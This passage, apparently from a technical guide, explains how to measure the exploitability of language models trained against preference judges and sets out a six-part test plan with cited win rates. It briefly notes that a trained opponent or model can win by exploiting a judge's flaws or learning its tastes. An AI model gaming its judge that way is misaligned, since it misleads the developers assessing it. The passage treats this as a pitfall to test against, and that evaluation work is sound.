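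No one can search all possible opponents of a language model, so a test gives only a lower bound on how badly the model can be beaten, set by the strongest opponent tried. Researchers who study games tighten this bound by training an opponent to beat a frozen agent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, did this with search and reinforcement learning, and their opponent learned to exploit an agent built with AlphaZero, a self-play system for board games. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) notes that the result is still a lower bound, because the trained opponent is not perfect. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses the strongest of three separately trained opponents to reduce the underestimate.

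Combining opponents can also tighten the bound. Suppose two opponents each beat the model 45% of the time. One wins 70% on coding prompts and 20% on writing prompts, and the other does the reverse. An opponent that used the first for coding and the second for writing would win 70% overall, so the model's exploitability is at least 20 points.

Noise has the opposite effect and inflates the strongest opponent's measured win rate. If ten opponents are exactly as good as the model and each is compared with it once on each of 805 prompts, the highest-scoring opponent will appear to win about 52.7% of the time on average, assuming independent errors. Developers should therefore choose the strongest opponent, or combination of opponents, on one set of prompts and measure its win rate on another. An opponent trained against a judge may also win by exploiting the judge's flaws, so developers should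 check the result with a second judge.

### A test plan

Each part of the following plan guards against a different false conclusion.

1. Test against several opponents, including the starting model, checkpoints from throughout training and other models of similar strength. Otherwise, a model that is circling can appear to improve, because it beats its latest predecessor. Report each win rate separately, since an average can hide losses. In the poker tournament of Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, Grok 4 had the third-highest average winnings of ten models but a winning record against only three of its nine opponents.

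2. Use a judge that played no part in training, preferably from a different model family, and have people check a sample of its verdicts. A model that has merely learned the training judge's tastes would otherwise seem to have become better in general.

3. Show every pair in both orders, so that an effect of position doesn't pass for a preference. When Xu and colleagues drew one judgment per pair and prompt, in random order, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. This cycle was absent when they averaged both orders.

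4. Report win rates with and without length control. The controlled figure prevents the conclusion that a model improved when its answers only became longer. Yi-34B-Chat was 7th of 20 on AlpacaEval without length control, 14th with it and 17th in the Arena. The uncontrolled figure is still useful because the adjustment is a statistical estimate and may remove credit for helpful detail.

5. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts, keeping all judgments of a prompt together. Judging 805 prompts in both orders gives 1,610 verdicts, but if the two orders always agree, the second adds no information. Treating all verdicts as independent would then shrink the 95% interval from ±3.5 to ±2.4 points and make chance differences look real. Chance can also create cycles between models. For the game Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found an average of two cycles among eight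 models in samples of 1,000 games, but none in the full set of 31,472.

6. Train a model with an ordinary scalar reward on the same comparisons, with the same starting model, prompts, computing budget and amount of tuning. Without it, developers may credit the handling of cycles with a gain that came from better data or a better judge. In experiments by Zhang and Ranganath on two data sets, the best settings with a Bradley–Terry reward beat the starting model 70.5% and 66.7% of the time. The best settings with a judge that reads both responses reached 69.9% and 65.1%. The worst setting with the Bradley–Terry reward won only 33.8% of the time on the first data set, so a poorly tuned baseline could make almost any method look good. These models trained against a fixed opponent, so the experiments don't test self-play. A benefit from handling cycles should show up as lower exploitability than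 the scalar-reward model on prompts where repeated votes have confirmed a cycle, even if the two models have the same win rate against the starting model.
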